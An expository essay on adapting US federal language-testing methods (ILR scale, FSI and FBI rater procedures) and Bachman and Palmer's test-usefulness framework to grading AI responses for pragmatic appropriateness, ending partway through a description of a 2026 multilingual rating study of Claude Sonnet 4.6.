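# Grading AI responses for pragmatic appropriateness with the methods of federal language testing

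## How federal language tests are scored

Pragmatic appropriateness is how well a response suits its purpose, its situation and the people involved. An AI model can answer a question correctly in faultless sentences and still be inappropriate, for example by guessing at a detail it should have asked about, or by writing to a bereaved stranger in the tone of a sales email. Pragmatic appropriateness can be divided into strategic adequacy, discourse coherence and sociocultural fit. Strategic adequacy is how well a response handles the task, for example by asking, inferring or repairing when information is missing. Discourse coherence is how well its parts connect and follow one another for the reader. Sociocultural fit is how well its register, politeness and cultural references suit the community it addresses.

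None of these qualities has an answer key, so somebody has to judge them. US government agencies have made comparable judgments about people since the 1950s. They rate the foreign-language ability of diplomats, linguists and soldiers using trained raters, written level descriptions and, in some agencies, several scoring factors. The language-testing scholars Lyle Bachman and Adrian Palmer developed a widely used framework for deciding whether a test of this kind serves its purpose. It is not yet known whether the federal methods and that framework can together produce reliable grades for AI responses, and there is little direct evidence. One 2026 study applied the federal scale to a model's responses, but much of the other evidence comes from essay scoring, summary rating and content labelling. Which methods might work for AI responses depends a good deal on how the federal tests work in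 practice, and the tests differ even though they share a scale.

### The ILR scale

The scale is named after the Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR), a group through which federal agencies coordinate language training and testing. It runs from 0, no functional ability, to 5, with "plus" levels such as 2+ for people who exceed one level without reaching the next. There are separate descriptions for speaking, listening, reading, writing, translation, interpretation and intercultural communication.

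Level 3 matters most in practice because it is the usual target for diplomats. In the 1985 wording, a level 3 speaker can participate effectively in most formal and informal conversations on practical, social and professional subjects. The speaker still makes mistakes, but they almost never interfere with understanding. The speaker may miss a proverb or a cultural allusion but can easily repair the conversation afterwards. The description therefore already mixes coherence, repair and cultural reference with grammar and vocabulary.

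*An overview of the history of the ILR Language proficiency skill level descriptions*, by Martha Herzog, traces the scale to 1952, when the Civil Service Commission had to inventory government employees' language skills and had only course grades and self-reports like "fluent in French" to work from. The Foreign Service Institute (FSI), the State Department's training school, took up the problem. An interagency committee under FSI's dean, Henry Lee Smith, devised a single scale from 1 to 6 for "language" as a whole. In a 1955 survey using the new scale, fewer than half of Foreign Service officers reported a level useful to the service. By 1958, all of them had to take tests.

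The first tests were unreliable. FSI's teachers found the scale hard to apply consistently, results varied between testers, and people thought the tests were much easier in some languages than in others. In response, FSI split the scale by skill and set up an independent testing office in 1958, which designed a structured interview and a standard set of scoring factors. Herzog says these factors focused testers on the same aspects of a performance and let FSI check whether raters agreed. She reports a high degree of consistency afterward but gives no figure. Several agencies jointly wrote formal descriptions of the base levels in 1968, and the 1985 revision added full descriptions of the plus levels.

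### What raters do and what goes wrong

In holistic scoring, a rater gives one overall score for the whole performance, such as a 2+ for an interview. A rater using multi-trait scoring instead scores defined qualities separately, giving, for example, a 3 for vocabulary and a 2 for organization. The choice affects both what users can learn from a score and how much work the rater has to do.

Severity is a rater's consistent tendency to score the same performances lower than other raters do, such as giving a 2+ where colleagues give a 3. Halo is the influence of a rater's general impression on scores for separate traits, as when an examinee's fluency leads a rater to score the organization of a rambling answer too high. Averaging scores across several raters reduces the effect of one severe rater, but it does much less to correct a halo effect that all of them share.

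Agencies try to limit both problems by calibrating raters, which means training them and checking their scores against sample performances with agreed levels. For example, ten raters might score the same recording, compare their scores with the level agreed in advance, and discuss their errors. How much this training changes the way raters score depends on what they are rating.

### How FSI arrives at a level

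According to *The FSI Testing Context* (2020), a chapter of a study that FSI commissioned from the US National Academies, the school itself gave 3,364 tests in 63 languages in fiscal 2018. Scores affected tenure, promotion, postings and pay. In certain priority languages, an officer received an extra 5 percent of salary for level 2 in both speaking and reading, 10 percent for level 3 and 15 percent for level 4.

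Two people conduct each test. The tester talks with the examinee in the foreign language, while the examiner gives instructions in English and keeps time. In the version that the National Academies described, the speaking test began with a social conversation, followed by a short statement and discussion on a work topic. The examinee then interviewed the tester and reported each answer in English. In a separate reading test, examinees read articles in the foreign language and explained in English what they had understood.

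The tester and examiner first discuss their overall impression of the performance and tentatively agree on an ILR level. They then consider the examinee's strengths and weaknesses on five factors: comprehension, ability to organize thoughts, grammar, vocabulary and fluency. Each of them separately scores every factor, and the scores add up to an index on a 120-point scale. They compare the index with the tentative level and may adjust the level. They follow this process once for speaking and once for reading.

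If the pair agree on level 3 but the examiner's five numbers add up to a total more typical of a 2+, they review the performance again. Perhaps the examinee spoke fluently but organized the argument badly, and they overlooked the poor organization at first. The factors here are a check on a holistic rating, and the examinee does not receive a profile of five scores. Another chapter, the National Academies' *Interpreting FSI Test Scores* (2020), goes further and says that the procedure produces the index but does not specifically use or report it.

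This check is limited because tester and examiner estimate the factors only after they have agreed on a level, so each already knows roughly what the total should be. Their estimates are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence for that level. The National Academies' *Possible Approaches for Assessing Language Proficiency in the FSI Context* raises a simple alternative, in which tester and examiner record their scores separately before they confer. FSI could then see how far apart the two scores usually are, which the consensus procedure hides.

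The list of factors also has a gap for anyone who wants to grade appropriateness. "Ability to organize thoughts" comes close to discourse coherence, but nothing on the list corresponds to politeness, register or cultural fit. Graders would have to credit a skilful request for clarification under comprehension or fluency.

### The FBI's translation exam

The National Academies note that FSI's consensus method differs from other agencies' methods. In the FBI's translation exam, by contrast, two raters work independently, and a third person, the certifier, decides when they disagree. The FBI has published this procedure almost step by step.

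The exam gives examinees 90 minutes to translate four passages into English. The passages are 90 to 115 words long and are written at levels 2, 2+, 3 and 4. The FBI prefers raters who do not know the source language, according to its slides *How LTAU Rates Translation Exams*. These raters are in the same position as the translation's end user, and they have to rely on two answer keys, a word-for-word rendering of the passage and an idiomatic translation. Raters must reach 3+ on an English writing test and attend a week of training.

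For each passage, the rater marks errors with a standard notation and then judges whether the translation meets the definition of success at that passage's level. The rater records that the translation matches the definition successfully, mostly, intermittently or rarely, or that the examinee translated less than half of the passage. The rater then uses a chart based on earlier ratings to see what level the pattern of labels across the four passages usually earns. An examinee who succeeds on the first two passages, mostly succeeds on the third and succeeds only intermittently on the fourth is a candidate for 2+ or 3. Before settling on a score, the rater reads the ILR descriptions of the likely level and the levels above and below it.

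Error counts never determine the score. *Rating Translation Exams According to the ILR SLDs for Translation Performance* (Jaewon Rodriguez, 2023) stresses that raters judge the whole production against the written standard, and that the ILR description, not the chart, is the final authority. One reason not to rely on the chart is that it differs from the earlier FBI slides. The slides assign level 2 to an examinee who mostly matches on two passages, intermittently on the third, and rarely on the last, while Rodriguez's chart assigns the same pattern a 1+. The difference may be a correction or a change of policy, but a rater who followed each source mechanically would have given the same person two different scores.

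The exam has a separate error label for register and tone, and these errors matter more at higher levels. At level 2, a translation can be awkward and still succeed if it conveys the facts. At level 4, success requires control of style and tone, and Rodriguez notes that a lapse in register can count as a mistranslation at the higher levels. Examinees never receive a separate score for appropriateness, but it becomes a condition of passing as the texts get harder.

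This reflects the idea that translation is a skill in its own right. Brooks and Brau, who studied FBI test results, say it requires reading one language, writing another, and what the ILR calls congruity judgment, the ability to choose the expression that best matches the intended meaning. Someone who reads the source well and writes fluently may still lack that judgment. Graders of AI responses could make a similar mistake if they treat a model's fluent prose as evidence of it.

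### Training, certification and review

The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 13* (2004) defined tested proficiency as a rating given by an FSI-certified examiner and officially recorded by FSI's testing unit. The National Academies recommend regular norming and recalibration after certification, because even well-trained scorers drift away from the standard, and from each other, over time.

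The FBI had built a similar routine by 2005. *High Stakes FL Testing in the Federal Government* (2005), by the ILR's testing committee, lists initial and refresher workshops for the bureau's speaking raters, as well as quality control and checks on rater agreement for both its speaking and translation tests. A more recent FBI course, described by Rachel Brooks in *Bias Awareness for Speaking Testers* (2023), trains testers to look for bias in the ILR descriptions as well as in themselves.

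Examinees can also contest a result. At FSI, they have 30 days to request a review, in which a third scorer rates the test again from the recording. David Sawyer (2022), then director of FSI's Language Testing Unit, wrote in *The Foreign Service Journal* that examinees typically request reviews of about 8 percent of tests a year. His unit had also been reviewing more than 20 percent of tests on its own initiative. Sawyer says the consistency of scoring meets or exceeds industry standards, but he gives no reliability coefficient.

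This system is harder to run in languages with few examinees. In fiscal 2018, 35 of FSI's languages had ten or fewer examinees each, while Spanish had 1,071. Languages with so few examinees have few recordings to calibrate on and few people qualified to do the calibrating. The National Academies found that in such languages the tester may even have taught the examinee early in training. Anyone who grades AI responses across many languages and communities will face the same shortage of raters.

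### Do the agencies agree with each other?

Agencies can use the same scale and still give the same speaker different scores. If the FBI's 3 is another agency's 2+, neither can safely accept the other's result. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence raised this problem in 2009. *Interagency Speaking Summits* (Brooks and Leishman, 2022) describes a comparability study that the FBI led in 2010 and 2011, covering Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Three agencies supplied testers and three supplied examinees. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a person tested at three agencies would receive the same ILR level at each. They also asked how to characterize any differences, and whether they could link the agencies' ratings so that a score from one would still be informative to another.

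Brooks and Leishman report no agreement rates from the study, which is a loss because the study bears directly on whether written descriptions can keep separate groups of raters consistent with each other. They do give its recommendation that the agencies meet, compare how they train raters and assign ratings, and work out best practices. That advice makes more sense if the ratings diverged than if they matched, but it doesn't show how large any differences were.

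The recommendation led to regular work. From 2015, government testers held summits, with joint norming sessions on most of the agendas, and between 2014 and 2021 a working group rewrote the ILR descriptions. *The ILR Skill Level Descriptions for the 21st century*, a 2023 conference abstract by two FBI language specialists, says the aim was to shift from measuring mainly correctness toward measuring effective communication, with more attention to task, meaning and contextual appropriateness. The working group also dropped standards based on membership of a social group, such as "well-educated speakers".

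Unlike the earlier study, a pilot of the new speaking descriptions includes a figure for rater agreement. Thirty-two testers from the CIA, the FBI, FSI and two Defense Department language schools rated performances in English, Mandarin and Spanish. Brooks and Leishman report a weighted kappa of 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and the weighting counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The average score did not differ significantly between the old and new descriptions (p = .097), and 92 percent of the raters found the new ones clearer.

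That is strong agreement, but the performances ranged from 0+ to 5, and raters have little trouble telling a beginner from an expert. Agreement would probably have been lower in a sample clustered around the border between 2+ and 3, where postings and pay are at stake. The 2022 slides on the pilot give 860 tests in three languages, while the 2023 abstract gives 40 participants, 120 tests in four languages and somewhat over 500 ratings. The 860 is presumably a count of ratings, and the study may have changed between the two reports.

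Raters can agree on an overall speaking level without agreeing on appropriateness. At their 2021 summit, the federal testers left several questions for later, including how to measure appropriateness and acceptability at all, and how to test culturally appropriate language without testing cultural knowledge. The FBI has since revised the "situation tasks" it uses to test pragmatic skills, and its language-specific materials now spell out cultural expectations that differ from American ones. The agencies with the longest experience were thus still working out how to elicit and judge appropriateness seventy years after the scale began.

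### The 2022 reforms

FSI began changing its own test in July 2022, after a task force reviewed the National Academies' study. Sawyer called the changes the most substantial in nearly fifty years. The school now caps scores at 4 by merging levels 4, 4+ and 5 into one category, "Advanced Proficiency". No State Department job requires more than a 4, and raters struggle to separate the top levels. FBI testers had the same difficulty. Brooks and Call (2021), in *Distinguishing Great from Brilliant*, reported that government testers had trouble agreeing on what a level 5 speaker must do, and that terms like "native speaker" helped them little.

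The phrase "native speaker" disappeared from the standard at the same time, because FSI adopted the revised ILR descriptions. Sawyer reasons that definitions of the term vary and that native speakers themselves range across the ILR levels. The change matters for applying the method to AI because a standard based on what an examinee can get done in a given setting, rather than on whether the examinee sounds like an educated native speaker, at least leaves room for examinees that are not people.

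The Foreign Service Institute also began to weight listening as heavily as speaking, and communicative effectiveness and fluency more heavily than grammatical and lexical precision. Its *Status of Language Testing Reforms* (2022) ranks the main abilities in a new order: functional ability, content meaningfulness, contextual appropriateness, and, last, precision of forms and meanings. Contextual appropriateness was not among the five factors used before.

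FSI changed the test to match. Examinees now role-play a gathering before a conference and introduce themselves professionally, so that personal details are less likely to bias the raters. They also receive a tailored report on their performance, where they used to get little more than a level. FSI planned to raise the share of tests it routinely reviews from just over 20 percent to 50 percent in the fall of 2022. Reviewing that many tests takes considerable resources, which suggests that FSI thinks high-stakes human ratings need a lot of checking even when certified raters produce them.

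### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The biggest change since then came on January 1, 2025, when, according to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2025), FSI moved to a single score based on the speaking test and dropped its separate reading assessment. The format of the speaking test stayed the same. The journal also says that the new score will "integrate" speaking and reading, which is hard to reconcile with a score based only on speaking. Later phases of the reform are supposed to bring reading, speaking and listening closer together. The single score gives its users less detail, since an officer who speaks at level 3 and reads at level 2 no longer has a separate number for each skill.

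Federal agencies do not all use the same descriptions of the score levels. The working group's revised versions are public, but the Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR) stresses that posting them does not oblige agencies to use them. The FBI and FSI adopted them, while the Defense Department has its own edition, dated May 2022, which keeps the short level titles that its personnel systems rely on. In July 2026 the Roundtable's website still listed both the revised and the older descriptions, so a claim that someone is "at ILR level 3" may need a note on which text the rater used.

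FSI has been testing its own rubric. *An Overview of FSI's Speaking/Listening Rubric Pilot* (Sawyer, Grippando and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 22 raters applied a draft to 352 tests in six languages. For each part of the test, the raters scored four qualities: conversational fluency, listening comprehension, production quality (grammar and vocabulary) and interactional management, which covers how a speaker negotiates meaning and adjusts to context. This is multi-trait scoring, whereas the 2020 procedure used factors only to check an overall level.

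The team then ran a generalizability study, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Most of the variation should come from differences between examinees, and these accounted for 66 to 84 percent, depending on the language. Differences in rater severity accounted for 16 percent in Spanish and 7 percent or less in the other languages. The 84 percent figure is for Mandarin, whose components add up to 115 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong. Every proposed cut score, including the one between 2+ and 3, had a dependability of at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Where the boundary between two levels was unclear, the team chose the cut score that favored the examinee.

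However, an exploratory factor analysis found that the four qualities behaved statistically like a single quality. The scale's levels also stopped working as distinct grades when there were more than six, so FSI cut the rubric to six. FSI also wrote separate criteria for the part of the test in which examinees gather and report information. As of January 2025, the revised version was still a pilot, and it is unclear whether FSI has since put it into daily use.

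Of the four qualities, interactional management is closest to strategic adequacy. One of the Russian raters, thinking aloud while scoring with the draft, admitted still struggling to understand and use the descriptions of this quality. After the pilot, FSI redefined it as the ability to take turns, move between topics, ask follow-up questions and clarify understanding.

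## Bachman and Palmer on language ability and test usefulness

In *Language Testing in Practice*, Bachman and Palmer (1996) present two tools in separate chapters, though people often treat them as one. The first is a model of language ability, which lists what someone has to know and do to use a language. The second is a set of six qualities for judging whether a test serves its purpose. A rater can score a response on register, which is part of the ability model, but not on practicality, which is one of the six qualities and describes the test itself.

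The ability model isn't a rubric either. Fulcher and Davidson (2007), in *Language Testing and Assessment*, argue that testers can build a test from a detailed specification but not from a general model. Someone still has to choose which parts of the model matter, describe levels of performance and attach samples. Confusingly, Bachman and Palmer use "rubric" to mean the part of a test task that structures it and limits how people may respond, rather than a scoring guide.

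### The model of language ability

The model grew out of a 1980 paper by Michael Canale and Merrill Swain, who divided communicative competence into grammatical, sociolinguistic and strategic parts. Bachman rearranged and extended these parts in 1990, and he and Palmer revised the result in 1996. In their version, a language user has language knowledge and strategic competence.

Language knowledge has four parts, two of which concern form. Grammatical knowledge covers vocabulary, syntax, and pronunciation or spelling. Textual knowledge covers cohesion and rhetorical organization. Cohesion is the explicit links between sentences, such as pronouns and "however". Rhetorical organization is the conventional order of a text like a complaint or a lab report.

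The other two parts concern use. Functional knowledge is knowing what an utterance does, which may be to convey information, get somebody to act, help a person find something out, or amuse. Sociolinguistic knowledge is sensitivity to dialect, register, naturalness, cultural references and figures of speech. For example, "Could you possibly look at this by Friday?" is grammatically a question about ability. A listener uses functional knowledge to recognize it as a request, and the speaker uses sociolinguistic knowledge to judge that it suits a senior colleague but may sound sarcastic to a child.

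Speakers use this knowledge through strategic competence, which Bachman and Palmer describe as three metacognitive strategies, or mental processes for managing other mental processes: setting goals, assessing and planning. As Fulcher and Davidson summarize Bachman's 1990 account, assessing includes working out what information the goal requires, what language the speaker has available and what the listener already knows, then judging whether the communication succeeded. If a tourist asks the way to "the station" in a town that has two, a helpful resident notices that the request is ambiguous and plans a question before giving directions.

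Performance also depends on two things outside language knowledge: topical knowledge, which is what the person knows about the subject, and the person's emotional response to the subject. Separating topical knowledge from language knowledge helps anyone grading appropriateness, because an answer to a tax question can be tactful, clear and well organized but give the wrong rate.

Clark-Gareca (2010) reports in a review that Bachman and Palmer's 2010 book, *Language Assessment in Practice*, largely repeats their earlier account of language knowledge, with a longer treatment of genre as the main addition.

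### Deriving the three traits

Strategic adequacy, discourse coherence and sociocultural fit all derive from this model, but Bachman and Palmer did not define them, and none corresponds exactly to a single part of it.

Sociocultural fit comes closest. It is sociolinguistic knowledge as it appears in a response, although it includes politeness, which Bachman does not list separately. In 1995, Marianne Celce-Murcia, Zoltán Dörnyei and Sarah Thurrell published a rival model that includes politeness conventions under sociocultural competence. Bachman also explained naturalness as what one would expect a native speaker to say in the context, the kind of standard that the revised ILR descriptions abandoned. Graders can instead ask whether the intended readers would find the wording fitting, but then they have to specify who those readers are.

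Textual knowledge covers only the formal side of discourse coherence. Fulcher and Davidson point out that Bachman dropped "coherence" as a heading when he reorganized the earlier models. He kept cohesion under textual competence and moved coherence in with language functions. Discourse coherence as a trait is closer to Canale's 1983 category of "discourse competence", the ability to produce a unified text, which kept the two together. A rater who looked only for cohesion would give too high a score to this response: "The museum opens at nine. Nine, however, is a square number. It is therefore worth bringing an umbrella." It has a connective or a repeated word at every join but makes no sense as advice.

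The match is loosest for strategic adequacy. Canale and Swain defined strategic competence narrowly, as the ability to get past problems in communication. Celce-Murcia and her colleagues gave examples such as asking for clarification, checking that the listener has understood and rephrasing one's own words. A rater can observe all of these. Bachman and Palmer use the same term for a set of mental processes behind all language use, whether or not there is a problem. Strategic adequacy combines the observable behavior in Canale and Swain's definition with Bachman and Palmer's idea that such behavior should serve a goal.

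A rater of text sees only the result of those processes. Suppose a user asks for "a letter to my landlord about the deposit" without saying whether the landlord is demanding a deposit or refusing to return one. If the response asks which, the question may come from recognizing the gap or from a habit of ending every response with a question. The rater can score how well the response handled the request, but not the goal setting or the planning. Varying the task would help somewhat. If the same system asks the question when the detail is missing and writes the letter when the detail is there, habit becomes a poor explanation, though the rater is still inferring the process from a pattern of responses. FSI testers face the same difficulty with human examinees, since they hear only what the examinee says.

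Strategic competence also overlaps with the other two traits because it governs the use of all language knowledge. For example, deciding to open a letter with condolences before turning to the unpaid bill involves planning, text organization and cultural fit. Bachman and Palmer studied whether raters' scores can separate components of language ability, but the model does not make clear whether they can separate these three traits.

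The three traits leave out grammar and factual accuracy. The language-testing researchers Reed and Cohen, who reviewed work on raters of speech, warn that raters without a scale for accuracy may take marks off for errors under "task fulfilment" because they have nowhere else to record them. Graders who score only the three traits would probably need separate places to note language errors and factual errors, even if nobody used those notes.

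Language testers also disagree about what a score on a trait describes. Bachman models an ability that a person carries from one situation to the next. Fulcher and Davidson, following the language tester Carol Chapelle, set out three main positions. On one view, a score reflects a stable trait. On the opposite view, it reflects performance in one kind of situation and supports conclusions only about similar situations. On an intermediate view, performance is the product of traits, context and their interaction. Bachman traced this unresolved debate over some 45 years in a chapter of *Language Testing Reconsidered* (Fox, Wesche and colleagues, 2007), and concluded that supporters of a purely social account had left important issues unsettled. A grader of AI responses can start with the narrower claim that a response suited its situation well or badly. Inferring that the system that wrote it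 has sociolinguistic competence requires further evidence.

### The six qualities of usefulness

The second tool applies to the test as a whole. In *Designing and developing useful language tests*, a chapter revised from a 1997 talk, Bachman defines usefulness as an overall quality that results from "the appropriate balance among several individual qualities". He lists reliability, construct validity, authenticity, interactiveness, impact and practicality.

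Reliability is consistency of measurement. An examinee's score should not depend much on who marked the test, which version they took or what day they took it. Construct validity is how meaningfully and appropriately scores can be interpreted as signs of the ability the test is meant to measure. If fast typists do better on a writing test because they finish in time, the score partly measures typing speed.

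Authenticity is how far the features of a test task correspond to those of tasks in the "target language use domain", the situations outside the test to which score users want to generalize. A hotel receptionist's domain includes calming an angry guest but not choosing synonyms from a list. Bachman judges this correspondence by comparing the two tasks on features such as the setting, the people involved, the material the person has to process and the response required. He advises developers to start with a needs analysis, pick out the tasks essential to the job, and avoid those that need specialist knowledge some examinees lack.

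Interactiveness is how much, and in what way, a task involves the examinee's own characteristics, such as language ability, knowledge of the topic and feelings about it. It does not depend on whether the task is a conversation, so an essay about a decision the writer regrets can be more interactive than a scripted dialogue.

Impact is the effect of the test and its scores on examinees, teachers, institutions and society. Practicality concerns putting the test into practice, and above all whether the people, time and money it needs are available.

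Bachman and Palmer's central rule is that evaluators should judge the qualities together and for a particular use, so there is no general answer to how useful a test is. In a hypothetical case from Reed and Cohen, a shy high school student gets a low rating from a formal, middle-aged professor and a high one from a young teaching assistant who shares her taste in music. If the purpose is to pick people who can negotiate for a government agency, the friendly interview is the misleading one, because negotiators don't get to choose whom they face, even if the low rating seems unfair. Evaluators could judge the same ratings differently for another use.

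### A college exam judged by the six qualities

In *Evaluative commentary on a language test*, Nguyen applied the framework to a second-year English exam at a Japanese junior college. The exam takes 45 minutes and counts for 20 percent of the term grade. Six of its eight parts use questions with fixed answers, such as true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. In the other two, students write five sentences with given words (10 points) and a short essay (20 points).

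Because the answers are fixed, any teacher will award the same points. Nguyen argues that fixed answers also damage validity. In the reading section, worth 14 points, one question asks students to complete "Sea turtles are ..." with "dangerous", "endangered" or "danger". A student who remembers seeing "endangered" beside "sea turtles" in the passage can answer correctly without knowing what the word means. Only the last of the seven reading questions concerns a main idea. Each question has three options, so a student who guessed every answer would average between four and five of the 14 points. Guessing also weakens reliability, because the same student might score quite differently the following week, even if the markers agree.

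The essay has the opposite problem. Its topics relate to the students' lives, which should make it more interactive, and writing an essay shows more of what a student can do with English than ticking a box. But students learn only that they need "good paragraph structure and complete sentences", and markers have no scoring scheme, so one teacher may reward ideas while another penalizes spelling. Nguyen also cautions that if a scheme is so tight that raters must agree on a single correct answer, they will score consistently but no longer really be assessing writing.

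Replacing the essay with more multiple-choice questions would improve practicality and agreement between markers but reduce validity, authenticity and interactiveness. For this use, the losses seem to outweigh the gains. Teachers hand the papers back and discuss them in class, so an essay has teaching value, and the exam counts for only a fifth of one term's grade. A simple scoring scheme and a second marker for some of the essays would probably be enough. If a university used the same exam to decide admissions, an essay marked this way would be much harder to defend.

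### No rule for trade-offs

That conclusion about the essay is a judgment, and someone who cared more about consistent grades could look at the same facts and drop the essay. The framework has no rule for deciding between them. Bachman holds that developers can best find the right balance in each testing situation, and he doesn't specify how much weight each quality should get or how much reliability, say, to give up for more authenticity.

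Bachman and Palmer reasonably offer no fixed formula for weighing the qualities of a test, since any formula would be wrong for most uses. A classroom quiz and a test for air traffic controllers, for example, should not give practicality the same weight. But without a rule, a determined evaluator can excuse nearly any weakness by pointing to a strength elsewhere.

It also lets evaluators tick off the qualities one at a time. In *Evaluation of Technical Description Writing*, Naqvi (2026) used the framework to evaluate a test in which 34 engineering students in Oman described a hair straightener and suggested improvements to it. She concluded that the test was useful on all six dimensions. The students' average ratings on these dimensions ranged from 4.1 to 4.5, but students are not well placed to judge whether their own test was reliable.

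Two examiners marked every script, and Naqvi treats the lack of a significant difference between their average marks (p = 0.163) as evidence that they marked consistently. But examiners can have similar averages without agreeing on individual scripts. If one gives two scripts 60 and 80 and the other gives them 80 and 60, their averages are identical even though they disagree about both. Nothing in the framework would have helped her notice this problem, or see how much weaker the overall verdict becomes if the evidence for reliability fails.

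Fulcher and Davidson observed in 2007 that researchers had made little use of the "usefulness" framework. They explained that it demotes construct validity to one quality among several. By then, most of the field followed the psychologist Samuel Messick, who defined validity as the overall judgment of whether the evidence supports the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. Evaluations like Nguyen's and Naqvi's show that people continued to use the framework to assess tests at their own colleges, where a six-item checklist is convenient.

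### The assessment use argument

In a later article, published in 2005, Bachman replaced the balance with an argument in the form described by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Data support a claim, and a warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim. Backing supports the warrant, and a rebuttal states the conditions under which the step fails. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject, because the law generally makes people born there British. The conclusion fails if both his parents were foreigners or if he has since become a citizen of another country.

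Bachman joined two such arguments. The first leads from performance on the test to an interpretation of the score. That interpretation serves as the data for the second argument, which leads to a decision. The second argument needs four warrants: that the ability is relevant to the decision, that the score helps people make the decision well, that the intended consequences are beneficial, and that the score provides enough information. The last warrant often fails for job tests, because an employer who knows that a nurse speaks good English still has to find out whether she has the necessary nursing skills.

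By 2010, Bachman and Palmer had turned this into a single chain, the assessment use argument. It runs from performance to score, then to interpretation, decision and consequences, and developers have to support a claim at each step. According to Clark-Gareca, they must show that scores are consistent, that interpretations are meaningful, impartial, generalizable, relevant and sufficient, that decisions are equitable and respect the community's values, and that the consequences are beneficial. The claims are numbered starting from the consequences, so a developer first says who should benefit and how, then works back to the test. ETS sets out the same chain for its TOEIC tests of workplace English, and Bachman (2015) still presented the approach as a series of claims and warrants in *Justifying the Use of Language Assessments*.

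Suppose the college used the reading section of the Japanese exam to decide which students should repeat a course. An evaluator who was balancing qualities could say that the section's consistent marking and low cost make up for its weak validity. Under the assessment use argument, they don't, because the decision depends on interpreting the score as reading ability, and the sea turtle question suggests that the score largely reflects word recognition. Even perfect agreement between markers wouldn't justify that interpretation. Strength in one step of the argument can't make up for failure in another, which is Bachman and Palmer's best answer to the objection about trade-offs.

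It is only a partial answer, because the chain has no threshold for how consistent a score must be, or how well an interpretation must generalize, before people may base a decision on it. They still have to weigh competing interests, particularly when they set a passing score. FSI did this in its rubric pilot when it resolved unclear boundaries in the examinee's favor. Under the argument, developers must state such a choice and defend it to the people it affects, which is better than leaving it implicit in an overall impression of balance. The chain also has no separate claim about cost. Clark-Gareca found that the 2010 book never mentions the qualities of usefulness and treats practicality as a real-world obstacle for developers.

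Arguments have another advantage over checklists, which Fulcher and Davidson take from the measurement specialist Edward Haertel. People who fill in a checklist tend to collect evidence in the test's favor, while having to consider rebuttals makes them look for evidence against it. The history of the cloze test, in which examinees restore words deleted from a passage, is a good example. Supporters claimed that it measured general language proficiency, since its scores correlated well with those from dictation and reading tests. Charles Alderson then showed that scores varied with the choice of passage, the rate of deletion, and whether markers accepted synonyms. Other researchers found that proficiency was not a single ability, so the claim failed even though the correlations were real.

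A rebuttal has to target a warrant, and Fulcher and Davidson think that Bachman himself got this wrong in 2005. He imagined a hotel that uses a language test for hiring, and his rebuttal was that a low scorer might get the job anyway because he is the owner's son. They point out that this is a reason to ignore the test and doesn't challenge its warrants. A proper rebuttal would be that receptionists at this hotel rarely use the language, or that a short interview identifies good candidates just as well.

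Bachman and Palmer also insist that each new use of a test requires its own argument. An agency that adopts a general language test for immigration decisions can't rely on the evidence that supported its use in classrooms. By the same reasoning, the evidence behind ILR ratings of diplomats doesn't carry over to a company that uses ILR levels to choose an AI model for a benefits helpline. The company would have to show that raters score the responses consistently, that the scores reflect how well the model deals with claimants, and that using the scores to choose a model leaves claimants better off.

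Even a complete argument depends on having something stable enough to interpret. Leung and Lewkowicz (2025), in *Test validation*, question whether this stability exists, citing the 2020 companion volume to the Common European Framework, Europe's counterpart to the ILR scale. They read its expanded notion of proficiency as including language use that depends on the particular interaction, so that nobody can prescribe it in advance or arrange it on a scale. This difficulty is less serious for grammar than for handling misunderstandings and for cultural fit, where the same reply may be tactful with one person and evasive with another.

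## The case for having language assessors grade AI responses

In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Camelia Baluta argues that people trained to rate language on the federal ILR scale should help grade AI responses. She worked in language testing for 12 years at the Defense Language Institute, the US military's language school, and holds ILR assessor certifications. Her study is the only one so far to apply the scale to a model's responses.

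Baluta begins her argument by noting that most existing multilingual benchmarks measure how often a model correctly completes tasks with known answers, such as recalling a fact or solving a reasoning problem. But a response can be factually correct and still pragmatically inadequate. For example, a Romanian who asks how to honor a dead grandmother may receive accurate advice that would suit any family in Western Europe. Baluta thinks this is a particular risk in languages like Romanian and Italian, where models have plenty of training text and write fluently but may still follow English habits of discourse, partly because most of the people whose feedback shapes the models speak English.

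She accepts that software can detect differences between responses in two languages, but thinks it can't determine whether a difference is a fault or a sensible adaptation to the reader. She thinks an assessor can, because judging register, purpose and cultural fit is an assessor's job. She wants this expert reading to complement automated measures and benchmarks, not replace them.

### How the study worked

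During one week in April 2026, Baluta sent 12 prompts to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. She ran each prompt three times in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German, which produced 216 responses. She gave the model no standing instructions and left its randomness setting at the default, so the same prompt could produce different answers. The prompts ranged from ILR level 1 to 3+ and included a factual question, a request for emotional support, a moral problem and a piece of creative writing. The translations were meant to be equivalent in meaning and natural in phrasing rather than word-for-word.

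Baluta defines two measures. The Prompt Complexity Level is the ILR level a person would need to understand a prompt fully and respond to it appropriately. Elsewhere in the paper, she defines it as the level needed to write the prompt and understand what it asks for. That is a lower standard, since asking for advice about a bereavement is easier than giving it. The Response Adequacy Level is the ILR level a person would need to have written the response. She mainly asks whether the Response Adequacy Level varies by language when the Prompt Complexity Level stays the same. If a level 3 prompt got a level 3 response in English and a 2+ in Romanian, Romanian users would be getting a worse response.

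Software handled the first layer of the analysis. It counted words and sentences, looked for lists and hedging phrases, and measured how many letter sequences each response shared with the English one. For the second layer, Baluta read the responses herself and asked four questions:

- Does the formality of the response match the situation in the prompt?
- Does the response do what the user was trying to get done, at the level the prompt calls for?
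- Does it use a framing that suits the culture, or does it impose an English-language default?
- If it falls short of the prompt's level, does that happen in every language or only in some?

The questions about formality and framing cover most of sociocultural fit, and the one about the user's purpose is close to strategic adequacy. None covers discourse coherence. Baluta reported this second kind of analysis for five of the 12 prompts, which she chose because she expected them to be the most revealing.

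### Are the French responses really longer?

The French responses averaged 266 words, about 30 percent more than the German average of 205. Baluta suggests that French speakers may be getting more information, but she says someone would have to check whether the longer responses are more complete.

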